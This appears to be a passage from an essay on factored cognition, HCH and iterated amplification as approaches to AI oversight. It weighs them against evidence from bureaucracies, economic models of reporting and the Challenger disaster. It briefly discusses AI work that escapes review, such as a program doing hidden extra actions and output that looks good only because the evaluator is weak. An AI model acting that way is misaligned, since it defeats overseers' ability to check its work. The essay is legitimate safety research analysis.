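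He also compared factored cognition to a meeting at which each person presents a report and leaves, so nobody is there to say that they tried the next idea last week and it failed. Byrnes thinks a single mind works like a meeting where everyone stays, with much of its knowledge unused until something brings it to mind. Once a worker has left, later reports can't prompt them to recall something relevant.

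This is one engineer's testimony about design. A reviewer judging whether the finished device is safe may never need to know that a cheaper algorithm existed. But dangers, like good design ideas, can span several components, and a reviewer who sees only the laser will miss them.

### Understanding that no worker has

Wentworth expected a large tree to do poor work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also worried that a tree might do brilliant work that none of its members understood. In 2018 he set out his objections to the amplification step of Christiano's scheme.

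Yudkowsky began from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent replies to Chinese messages. He argued that if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person's own wishes still cannot affect the conversation, even to order food they like. In the same way, a thousand kind people who each carry out one step of a program they do not understand will not make the program kind.

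Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about curvature without computing the full table of second derivatives. As with Christiano's relativity textbook, each worker has a single day, which is enough to get from arithmetic to algebra. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of these workers would invent the method unless they were blindly operating some cleverer program, in which case they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill. He was more hopeful about a civilization of long-lived people as capable as Christiano, so part of his objection was to the short working life.

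Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole. He thought the harm came from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval, and he hoped to combine weak helpers without introducing such optimization. He believed that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he proposed that they find and try simple tasks on which they expected different results.

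Yudkowsky's other main objection was about imitating people. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person, but a machine able to produce one would already have to be extremely capable, and people would need some way to trust that machine. An imperfect imitation might pass every test and still do something the tests missed. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Checking that the program solves the cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to rely on an overseer that was smarter than the model and could inspect its inner workings, and on methods for finding the situations in which a model would fail. He said both were hard, open problems. Yudkowsky did not think the plan would work but still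 urged donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when nobody has even an overview of the problem. In the transit example, the person at the top has one, because they know they are choosing a transit system and why. Their good intentions can shape the decision as long as the three short answers they read cover what they would care about. If they couldn't understand the question even in summary, their intentions would have little influence on the decision.

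### Whether one indivisible piece is enough

Wentworth agrees that plenty of work divides well. Production lines divide the work of building a car, and competitive markets divide production among firms that make interchangeable products. He was also much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the physical world.

A commenter thought Wentworth was still underrating companies. Firms backed by the startup investor Y Combinator seemed to be worth more the more people they employed, and nearly all those that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 staff. Wentworth suspected that success led to the hiring, and pointed to Instagram, which had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also said that a hundred people obviously get more done than one. Factored cognition requires them to do so when nobody is allowed a large share of the thinking, and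 growing companies are weak evidence that this is possible, because their employees spend months learning the business.

His central claim is that relying on decomposition as the main way to make AI safe requires splitting the problem, then its pieces, and so on, and that a single piece people can't split without losing something crucial ruins the result. If a problem had 1,000 pieces to split, and people had a 99.9 percent chance of splitting each one successfully, independently of the others, they would split them all 37 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

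That calculation fits only some kinds of work. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* describes the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1966 classification of group tasks. A conjunctive task, such as roped climbing, requires every member to succeed. In an additive task, such as processing credit card applications, the group's output is the sum of what its members do, so one failure affects only one application. In a compensatory task, the group combines its members' judgments, for example by averaging several forecasts of a share price, so one bad forecast does limited damage. Wentworth treats all of AI safety as a conjunctive task.

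Oversight involves different kinds of tasks. Passenger forecasts for a transit plan can be averaged. To reject a bad plan, an overseer needs only one reviewer to find a fatal flaw, so the other pieces can go unexamined. A piece that can't be divided can go to a single specialist for six months. This breaks the rule that every worker sees only a little, but it does no harm to oversight if there are few such pieces and a specialist can handle them. If a piece is too large for any specialist, the overseer can refuse to approve anything that depends on it, but then loses whatever the AI system could have done with that piece.

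Approving a plan is much closer to the climb, because one missed flaw may be enough to cause a disaster. Extra reviewers help if the flaw is within one piece of the plan. If three people each have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting it, at least one will do so 87.5 percent of the time. Extra reviewers help far less if the flaw is in how the pieces fit together. For example, the tram tunnel might stay dry in ordinary ground but flood if dug under the eastern route. One team could correctly report that the tunnel will stay dry in ordinary ground, and another that the eastern route is cheaper. Assigning a hundred more reviewers to each question would only confirm both reports, because neither question covers digging the tunnel under that route.

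## The case that human bureaucracies are a poor guide

Some of Wentworth's readers accepted much of what he wrote about offices but thought it proved little about AI. People in a company have their own ambitions, draw salaries and take months to train, whereas the workers in a tree of questions would be copies of one person or model. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post. Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, had a similar argument with him under a different post.

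Dai, Collman and Shah disputed Wentworth's confidence that the record of human organizations had already settled the matter, but none of them presented HCH as a finished plan. Dai was fairly skeptical of it overall, and Collman was unsure that it could solve every kind of problem. Shah thought the hard part was getting a model that simply tries to do its task, before anyone arranges copies of it into a tree.

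### Members who want different things

Dai's objection came from the economics of firms. Economists use models in which people want different things to explain why large companies exist and why monopolies are wasteful. Dai argued that if everyone in these models wanted the same thing, most or all of the waste would disappear, and it would be puzzling that anyone works in a hierarchy instead of selling their labor job by job.

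Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, described a monopolist who doesn't know what each buyer would pay. Suppose a seller can make a pump for $20, and three buyers value it at $100, $70 and $30. A single price of $70 earns the most, so the third buyer goes without a pump worth $10 more to them than it cost to make. If the buyers honestly reported what the pump was worth to them, the seller could serve all three at different prices, but each buyer saves money by naming a low figure. Copies of an AGI that shared a single goal would have no reason to understate the pump's value.

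*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that companies bear the costs of auditing, displays of competence and self-serving employees because their workers' interests differ from the company's. These costs rise faster than the number of people, which is why companies stop growing. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow much larger.

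Shah had doubts at first, because his aims had not clashed with the company's at the large companies where he had worked. Instead, the company's plan, to the extent it had one, was too big and complex for him to understand easily. Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division runs like a separate firm and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest do significantly more harm than other coordination problems. Dai remained a little uncertain, because Hanson had also said that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Dai asked Hanson what the other causes were but got no answer.

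Separate divisions would suit a conglomerate that makes ships and yogurt, but they would help less with a transit plan, where the choice of route changes the cost of the tunnel.

Wentworth had studied the same economics but drew a different lesson from it. He thought a major difficulty was working out which people and decisions had produced a result, and that a group needs to know this even if nobody is trying to take undeserved credit. At most of the startups where he had worked, each with about 20 people, his colleagues seemed to share a goal and weren't competing for credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems.

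He also argued that prices would be useful in a group with only one goal, because they show how much a choice burdens other people. A commenter described a shared house that used prices this way early in the pandemic. The residents had been spending hours every week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends, so they replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. To set the price, they estimated the harm an infection would do to each resident in lost life, added up the estimates and divided by a million. A price of $1 therefore means they valued the harm of infecting the whole house at $1 million. A resident who wanted to attend a dinner carrying 50 microcovids could pay $50 or stay home. Although the residents trusted each other to report honestly, the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation.

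Dai didn't dispute this, but added that people with different interests would also distort the prices. Wentworth was right on the narrow point that people who share a goal still have to find out what problems their actions cause each other. His startups are reasonable evidence of how hard this can be, although they are one person's recollection. Neither example shows how much of the difficulty would remain in a tree of copies. The residents solved their problem with prices, and copies could use prices too. Prices are less useful for a danger like the flooded tunnel, which nobody knows about until someone puts two reports together. How much knowledge is lost as honest reports move up is a question for formal models of organizations.

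### Sharing knowledge as well as goals

Dwarkesh Patel goes further than Dai. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines AI workers merging minds throughout the company, so that what any copy learns reaches all the others with its context intact. The other workers would then know about the flooding on the eastern route without having to ask the one who knew.

Letting millions of copies share everything would solve much of Wentworth's problem and might produce a better transit plan, but it would also eliminate the tree. Each worker in the tree sees little so that a person can judge its step from the question and the material that came with it. Without the tree, the overseer may have no small steps left to check.

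Copies may also have to become less alike to specialize. Dai noted this problem for digital copies of people. An organization that gives each job to whoever does it best ends up with many different people, whose values differ. Dai expected copies of an AI system to avoid the problem by specializing while keeping the same goal. Shah pointed out that AI services optimized for separate tasks would probably have conflicts like those between employees and employers. Separately trained tunnel and tram models might each favor plans that score well in their own specialty. The argument from a shared goal is therefore much stronger for identical copies than for a team of specialists.

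### Labor that costs almost nothing

Dai's other point was that people are expensive. A city that would like 50 engineers to check a tunnel may afford only three. Wentworth had argued that coordination is scarce, and Dai asked whether it would still be scarce if an organization could add coordinators almost for free.

Wentworth replied that if hiring more coordinators kept paying off, he would expect institutions to spend the largest part of their budgets on them, and most don't. Suppose the first coordinator saves a firm $500,000 a year and each additional one saves 40 percent as much as the one before. If the salary is $100,000, the firm hires two, who together save $700,000. An unlimited supply of free coordinators would save only about $133,000 more.

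The argument works if firms already hire as many coordinators as are worth their salaries. Wentworth himself suggested that they might not, because managers do the hiring and new coordinators would compete with them for influence. He also gave Dai's point some weight because very good coordinators cost so much. Copying would help most here, since another copy of an excellent coordinator costs no more to run than another copy of a mediocre one, but someone would first have to train a model that coordinates excellently.

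One commenter noted that adding a level of depth in iterated amplification takes another round of training, while adding copies at the same level requires fewer resources. It is therefore easier to get a tenth opinion on the flood report than to support a longer chain of reasoning about it.

### Copies with the same habits

Shah thought typical officials don't seem to be pursuing their bureaucracy's goals at all. Wentworth asked why copies of a model would be different, given that most proposals train models to imitate people. Shah said he had in mind a model about as competent as a person that was only trying to do its task. He added that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less politics because they were identical.

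The first answer is better than the second. Two copies of an ambitious official would each want the same promotion for himself. Collman was more careful, saying that the workers in HCH would share all their non-selfish values. The tree has no promotions to fight over, but that is due to its design and would be equally true if the workers were all different.

Wentworth said he had mostly been thinking of persuasive messages, which can crowd out true ones even when everybody means well. Shah agreed that this could become a major problem, but he saw no good evidence from real organizations that it alone makes teams not worthwhile.

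His argument about procedures persuaded Wentworth more. A human office has to teach its procedures to every employee. If a careful method of reporting uncertainty takes 200 hours to learn, an office of 1,000 people spends 200,000 hours learning it. A developer could teach it to one model and copy the model, so the same total teaching time would allow far more elaborate procedures. Wentworth accepted this and said that if such procedures would make HCH work better than existing institutions, proposals should make them central and researchers should already be testing them on people. He credited Ought with some work of this kind and didn't know of anyone else doing it.

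Some evidence suggests that practice helps people too. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a short survey of research on groups, describes a study in which groups that had worked together before detected deception better than newly formed ones. Earlier studies had found newly formed groups no better at it than individuals. But copying a procedure also copies its gaps. If a report form has no place to list the other parts of the plan that an answer depends on, every copy will omit them.

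Wentworth and Shah also compared how well they expected groups of their own copies to do. Shah expected a group of Shahs to do much better than he could alone, as long as they had time to learn a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he would. He thought a larger group would basically do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use many of its members. He also thought copies would do fine in something like a society, with small teams working in person, online forums for discussion between them and rewards for solving problems. Their disagreement is mostly about large numbers of copies, and about whether those copies should be arranged like an office.

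The last difference Shah listed was that outsiders watch large organizations and impose rules on them that small teams can ignore. Startups, for instance, sometimes get away with breaking the law. He presumed that nobody would impose such rules on a safety method. A commenter replied that overseers would have their own rules, such as requiring workers to keep their reasoning transparent. Shah expected overseers to pay much closer attention to their rules than the public does, but he was unsure whether requiring transparency would itself cause bureaucratic problems. The commenter's objection seems right about oversight. Offices write reports in a fixed format partly so that auditors can follow them, and people supervising a tree step by step likewise need its workers to present their reasoning in a consistent, readable form.

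### Spending most of the effort on checking

Collman, a defender of HCH, wanted the tree to spend nearly all its effort on checking itself, with the top question passed down whole to many teams. He thought the comparison with bureaucracies mostly showed that a tree would be inefficient, which matters little for an imaginary tree with unlimited workers. Workers would also ask about ambiguities at every step, and could follow pointers back up the tree to see why someone had asked them their question.

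This largely answers the worry that the person at the top has to split a question before anyone understands it. Someone further down still has to split it, but many teams can try different ways and others can compare the results. Wentworth replies that every team might misunderstand the same English sentence. That is a good reason to ask about ambiguities, but a weaker reason to think the arrangement would fail.

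He had a stronger reply about judgment, which was that someone who can't tell which geologist to believe may be no better at choosing between the geologists' critics. Shah has since described the same danger in *rohinmshah's shortform*, where he compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people, including people more competent than himself. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. He considers such risks more severe with AI, but not different enough to change his approach. Employers do manage to hire people who know more than they do, so the problem isn't hopeless. However, they usually get to see how the work turns out, and an overseer may have to decide before then.

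Wentworth also objected that the checking would itself be hard. When another commenter suggested devoting 90 or 99 percent of the effort to incentives, monitoring and training, he answered that these problems seemed about as difficult as making AI safe, and that the tree would have to solve them too.

The two sides disagreed most about questions that nobody thinks to ask. Collman was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would find a remedy for every problem raised so far. Wentworth repeated his point that watching a scheme run doesn't reveal which questions are missing. He argued that asking HCH for them would only hand the difficulty to someone else, so the team shouldn't expect to work out anything with HCH that they couldn't work out beforehand.

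That conclusion goes too far. People often recognize an important question that they would never have thought of themselves. The bakery owner would have known immediately that "What if an oven breaks down?" mattered to her contract.

Separate teams can estimate how many dangers they have missed, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 40 dangers in a transit plan, another lists 50, and 20 dangers appear on both lists. If the teams searched independently and every danger was equally easy to find, there should be about 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100 dangers. Together the teams have found 70, so they have missed about 30.

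Copies make this estimate much less reliable. Suppose there are 100 dangers, but 50 of them would never occur to any copy of a particular person. One team of copies finds 40 of the other 50 and the second team finds all 50, so 40 dangers appear on both lists. The same calculation now gives 40 × 50 ÷ 40 = 50 dangers, and the search looks complete even though it missed half of the 100 dangers. Wentworth's reply is much stronger against a tree of copies than against a varied group of people. Collman's suggestion of putting a team of different people in each position would help.

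Collman admitted that nobody could be more than fairly confident in a scheme that relied on human judgment. He saw no strong reason to expect a careful tree to give a wrong answer instead of reporting its limits and suggesting what to try next. He was less sure about iterated amplification, where such elaborate structures would be impractical. This is a large concession, because developers can run iterated amplification but not HCH.

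### What tests can reach

Wentworth defended his reliance on real organizations by saying that they provide far more evidence than any other source, at far lower cost. That is a good reason to start with them, but researchers can also test several of the claimed differences directly, with people or with copies of AI models.

Researchers could test the value of shared goals by paying some groups only for the group's result and others partly for individual credit. If the first groups did nearly as badly as the others, conflicting interests would not be the main problem. Researchers could also test the value of practiced procedures by giving the same task to new groups and to groups that had used a procedure for weeks. Shah, who correctly predicted poor results in an early relay experiment, suspected that agreeing on a procedure in advance would have improved the results considerably.

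Cheap redundancy is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can count how often workers make the same mistake. In one of the experiments that AI Impacts describes, the average of a group's guesses about an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and larger groups did better. Averaging helps because random errors tend to cancel out, but if a million copies all guess 10 percent too high, their average is also 10 percent too high. A 1932 experiment on group problem-solving raises a similar concern. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong. The person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the person who made it, and a copy of the person who made it might have accepted it.

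In another study in the survey, groups of two and four played twenty questions better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Members of such groups could generally see the whole problem and talk freely, so these results support small teams more than trees of isolated workers.

Shah's remaining argument concerns bureaucracies larger than any experiment can yet test. He noted that after 100 rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions per worker, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. That is about 10³⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹ times the number of people who have ever lived. A bureaucracy that large could use strategies that are impossible for an office. For example, it could consider every combination of 90 yes-or-no design choices and assign about a thousand workers to each one.

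Wentworth answered that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. The trend might reverse at some enormous size, but people could say that about anything, so the claim needs a reason behind it. This reply succeeds, and Shah accepted much of it. He agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group of workers does at least slightly better than the one before, starting with a small team doing better than a single person. He mainly meant the number as a warning not to trust intuitions about giant trees. The warning also applies to Wentworth's expectation that an infinite bureaucracy would fail as ordinary ones do, only worse.

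In practice, nobody would run 10³⁰ workers. They would run one model that had been through 100 rounds of copying, and Shah himself thought it would probably be a relatively bad approximation of the full tree. If each round of copying lost even slightly more ability than the helpers added, the model would end up weaker than it started. Researchers can measure the gain and the loss over the first few rounds, but they would have to extrapolate to the rest, and either figure could change as the questions get harder.

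## Do reports lose information when everyone shares the same goal?

Small losses compound in a chain of reports, much as they do over rounds of training. The economist Oliver Williamson used this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms don't grow forever. He let α stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every handover, then α^*k* of the original intention survives *k* handovers. Six handovers leave about 53 percent when α is 0.9 and less than 2 percent when α is 0.5. Keeping 90 percent over six handovers would require an α above 0.98.

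Suppose a firm pays every worker and manager $100 a day, and each manager has ten subordinates. A production worker who followed the owner's wishes perfectly would make $200 worth of goods a day, and α is 0.9. With five handovers between the owner and the shop floor, 100,000 production workers make about $11.8 million worth of goods a day, and the wage bill is $11.1 million. A sixth handover would let the firm employ a million production workers, but they would make $106.3 million worth of goods a day and the wage bill would be $111.1 million, so the owner should stop at five. If there were no control loss, the firm could keep growing.

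Williamson gave two reasons why reports lose information even without bad faith. Each extra level of hierarchy adds another retelling, and a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Williamson thought executives would lose some control even if everyone had the same objectives, and more if they didn't. Dai expected shared goals to remove most of the waste in large firms, so the two disagree about how much would remain.

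The formula can't settle this, because α combines disobedience with misunderstanding. A clerk who ignores a tenth of his orders has the same α as one who misreads a tenth of them, although a bonus might fix the first problem and clearer writing the second. Williamson also assumed that α was the same at every level and that nobody recovers what an earlier level lost. The second assumption is too pessimistic for some messages. If each person passes on a yes-or-no answer correctly 90 percent of the time, two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right 63 percent of the time after six handovers, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. α also doesn't show which tenth of a report was lost, although losing the flooding matters more than losing the color of the trams.

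A tree of questions loses text by design. If the transit tree has three subquestions per worker and four levels below the top, and every answer fills Ought's limit of 400 characters, the 81 workers at the bottom write 32,400 characters. The person at the top reads 1,200, less than 4 percent as much. Much of the missing text may not matter, depending on what the reader has to decide. If the 81 workers each count passengers at one station and the city needs only the total, a single number is enough.

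### What supervision can fix

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that Williamson's limit on firm size depends on how supervision works. Control loss may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if they can't.

For example, a supervisor might spend an eight-hour day watching ten workers for 48 minutes each. Workers who know her timetable need to work only during those 48 minutes. Workers who don't know it could be caught whenever they idle, so a large enough penalty keeps them working all day. Someone can watch the supervisor in the same way, so effort doesn't have to fall from one level to the next.

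Later models also weakened Williamson's conclusion. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, reviews Yingyi Qian's 1994 finding that a well-designed firm's profit keeps rising with its size, though more and more slowly. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, whether growth has a limit depends partly on how quickly a manager's costs rise with the size of the group below.

Extra levels can even improve supervision. Le Bihan and Landa (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, studied chains such as voters, legislators, ministers and an official. Each overseer can spend resources to investigate, and then keeps or fires the person immediately below. Under some conditions, adding an overseer makes the official work harder, because the threat of being fired for poor effort becomes more believable. But if the overseers learn whether the policy succeeded before they decide, none of them investigates.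 Each keeps the subordinate after a success and fires the subordinate after a failure, as the voters would have done without them.

All of these results concern people who would rather do less work. Surprise visits don't help when a hardworking engineer leaves the flooding out of her report because she doesn't know anyone needs to hear about it. Le Bihan and Landa deliberately set control loss aside, so an extra level that improves effort in their model could still do harm in practice by adding another retelling.

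### Reports from someone with a different goal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyzes how much an expert with a known bias will reveal. The expert knows a number that the reader does not, and sends the reader a message. The message itself makes neither of them better or worse off, but the reader then takes an action that affects both. The expert prefers a somewhat different action from the one the reader would choose. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in. A *Corrigendum* to the article (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof but confirmed the theorem.

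Suppose a transit department knows how much its tunnel repairs will cost, while the city knows only that any amount from zero to $100 million is equally likely. The city wants to spend exactly that amount, but the department always wants $5 million more. If the city believed exact figures, a department that needed $40 million would ask for $45 million. The city would learn to subtract $5 million, the department would start asking for $50 million, and soon the city could no longer learn the repair cost from the exact figures.

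Departments can still report honestly if the grades are broad. With three grades, "low" means less than $13.3 million, "medium" means up to $46.7 million, and "high" means anything above that. The city spends the average for the reported grade, which is $6.7 million, $30 million or $73.3 million. A department that needs exactly $13.3 million would like $18.3 million, which is halfway between the first two payments, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A department that needs less prefers the lower payment, and one that needs more prefers the higher.

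To find the largest possible number of grades, put the figures on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the bias *b*. Let each side's loss grow with the square of the distance from its preferred action. A department on the border between two grades has to be indifferent between them, which requires each grade to be 4*b* wider than the one below. If the lowest of *N* grades has width *w*, the widths add up to

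*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

The lowest grade must have some width, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* has to be less than 1. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), a set of lecture slides, derives an equivalent condition. At *b* = 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 with three grades and 1.2 with four, so the department can use at most three. At *b* = 0.01, it can use up to seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, it can't credibly report anything.

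A small bias therefore leads to a larger spending error. With three grades, the typical gap between what the city spends and what the tunnels need (the square root of the average squared gap) is about $12.6 million, even though the two sides disagree by only $5 million. With no report, it would be about $29 million. Both the city and the department would be better off if the city could trust an exact figure.

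When interests match (*b* = 0), full disclosure is possible but not guaranteed. Dean gives the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members have no reason to mislead each other. But Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that there is always another equilibrium, in which the messages are meaningless and the reader ignores them. Colleagues with one goal still need to agree on what their words mean and to expect others to act on them. This should be easier for copies of one model than for strangers.

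A biased expert can also be trustworthy about some things and not others. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better. In the example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and also leaves the buyer better off. A transit department that always wants more money might likewise rank its repairs honestly if it has no favorites among them.

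These models assume that messages arrive as the sender wrote them. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, added accidental errors and found that a few can help when interests differ. At *b* = 0.1, the expert can normally use only two grades. If one message in 126 is an error, three grades become possible, and the reader's average squared error falls from 37/1,200 to 36/1,200. Because a "low" report might be a mistake, the reader responds to it with a slightly higher action. The expert wanted a higher action anyway, so is willing to make a finer distinction at the low end.

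Blume and colleagues list three ways a spoken message can go wrong: the speaker picks the wrong words, the listener mishears them, or the listener misunderstands what they mean. A common goal prevents none of these errors. Errors can have a compensating benefit when goals differ, but colleagues who share a goal already tell each other everything, so they have nothing to gain from them.

### Teams with one goal

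Economists also have a theory of groups in which nobody has a reason to mislead. Marschak called such a group a team in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. The members of a team all receive the same payoff, but each sees different information and acts on it (Garicano and Prat 2011, *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*). To compare two ways of sharing information, an economist works out the best rule for every member to follow under each one, then compares the average payoffs.

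In the transit plan, again with invented figures, a planner chooses between an eastern and a western route. The eastern route saves $100 million if the ground is dry but loses $300 million overall if it is wet, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is wet. A geologist who shares the planner's goal knows which it is. If they can't communicate, the planner should choose the eastern route, which is worth $20 million on average. If the geologist can tell the planner the truth, the plan is worth $80 million on average, because the planner builds in the east only when the ground is dry. If the message is right 90 percent of the time, the plan is worth $66 million. If the message goes through six people who each pass it on with that accuracy, the plan is worth about $28 million, only about $8 million more than with no communication.

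A team can sometimes leave out communication and lose little output. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, considered a team that runs many separate processes. A central manager who knows everything divides the resources, while the manager of each process makes local decisions knowing only about that process. In a large team, telling every local manager about all the other processes raises average output by almost nothing. In a chain of bakeries, for example, head office might need to know how much flour each bakery uses, but a baker in one town would gain little from hearing about the ovens in another.

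The result holds only if the conditions affecting each process are independent of those affecting the others. In the transit plan, the choice of route determines which ground the tunnel goes through, so the planner's decision depends directly on what the geologist knows. In a related result published in 1980, Jacques Crémer showed that a firm should group its units so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. People in different divisions then need little communication, because they have a good idea of what the others will need.

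Garicano and Prat see a weakness in team theory, which can be used to calculate the value of better communication but not the resources it would require. In the theory, extra information never makes a team worse off because its members can ignore it, but someone has to read a report before knowing that it is safe to ignore.

Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1988) included this cost in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*. Their managers have no conflicting objectives, but they don't have time to study everything, and the less time they spend on a unit, the less accurately they know its costs. A firm hires more managers when their wages are lower, which supports Dai's point about cheap coordinators. It hires few if managers are bad at the job, and also if they are very good, because a few excellent ones can find nearly all the savings.

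These theories show how honest reports can lose information. Finding out how much they lose in practice requires evidence from people.

### Honest conclusions without their evidence

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) assumed that government officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. He predicted that they distort both the information they send up and the orders they pass down, and that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate as the number of levels grows. The people at the top then get a picture that is too rosy and too close to what they already believed, while the people at the bottom may do things unrelated to anyone's official goals.

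Downs presented these as hypotheses and offered no data for them in the paper. He developed the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Because he assumed self-interest, his predictions can't show how much distortion would remain without it. He did expect offices to be easier and cheaper to run when their members share goals, and he thought offices recruit selectively and promote ideologies for this reason.

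James March and Herbert Simon had already described how reports can lose information even when no one acts out of self-interest. In *Organizations* (1958), they pointed out that people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences without the evidence. They called this uncertainty absorption. The next reader can't check the inference and has to decide how far to trust the person who made it.

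Suppose a geologist drills 12 holes along the eastern route and finds ten dry and two damp. She reports that the ground is generally suitable. Her manager writes that geology presents no major obstacle, and the next manager up includes the eastern route in a list of feasible options. Each statement fairly summarizes the one before. But someone reading the list can't tell how many holes were drilled or that two of them were damp.

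### Passing a message down the line

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person read a passage or look at a drawing and reproduce it, then gave that version to the next person, and so on. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Opinions and conclusions sometimes turned into their opposites, while the participants were often satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details. In one series, 18 people redrew an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

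Williamson relied on these experiments for his claim that control loss doesn't require conflicting goals. The participants had no budget to protect and nothing to gain from turning an owl into a cat. Henry Roediger and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2014 and found that virtually all of them confirmed that more people in the chain meant more errors.

The errors are also systematic. In a 1941 experiment, Tresselt and Spragg gave people information that led them to expect a certain kind of story, and this changed how much they distorted the story and in which direction. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues found something similar in 2015, when they had people pass information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. The messages became shorter, less accurate, and less alike across chains. People passed on their sense of how dangerous the chemical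 was better than they passed on the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already thought.

This is strong evidence that honest people lose information, but it probably exaggerates how much is lost in an office. Bartlett's participants worked largely from memory and couldn't go back to the original, whereas office workers can attach it to their reports. A chain of language models can forward a text without changing a letter. The distortion returns when someone has to shorten the text, because they have to judge what matters to decide what to leave out.

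### Which kinds of control survive

William Ouchi, an organization theorist, measured how control passes through real hierarchies by combining 2,363 questionnaires into data on 215 departments. He distinguished between output control, which means judging people by results such as a month's sales, and behavior control, which means watching how they work. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi concluded that local conditions determine how closely a manager watches people's behavior, so nobody should expect behavior control to pass down a hierarchy.

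Ouchi also studied 78 department store companies and found that the larger ones relied more on measuring results. A sales figure means roughly the same thing to a shop manager and a chief executive, but judging how well a salesperson handles difficult customers depends on having seen those customers.

Ouchi's findings suggest that a hierarchy passes on results most easily, which poses a difficulty for Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal to supervise process instead of outcomes. The comparison is limited because Ouchi measured whether levels used similar kinds of control, not whether their reports were true. A false sales figure can pass through three levels unchanged. A supervisor of AI systems may also be able to check the record of a particular step, which a chief executive can't do for a past conversation in the shoe department.

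### The Challenger estimates

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report (*Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*) that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers were far closer.

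To turn the first figure into the second, each person in a chain of six would have to divide the risk estimate by about three. Random misunderstandings would sometimes raise the estimate. But a steady fall doesn't prove that anyone was protecting a budget, because honest people in the message experiments also changed stories to fit what they expected. The managers' figure may not have come up the chain at all. According to Feynman, NASA officials argued that success had to be nearly certain because the Shuttle carried people.

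Feynman offered two explanations for the gap and did not choose between them. Managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. The second explanation doesn't require a conflict of interest, so it could apply even to a team with one goal.

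The O-rings, the rubber seals that failed, provide better evidence for March and Simon's explanation. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, once a third of the way through, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. "A safety factor of three" sounds reassuring to a reader who doesn't know that it describes a partly eroded seal.

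On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after a call with NASA officials. The commission found that the most senior people responsible for the launch never heard about the objection. Some of the officials who did know testified that they considered the matter settled at their level. They may have honestly judged that their superiors didn't need to know, but the company also had a customer to please and NASA had a schedule to keep. The case shows how much information a reporting chain can lose, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from honest judgment and how much from competing goals.

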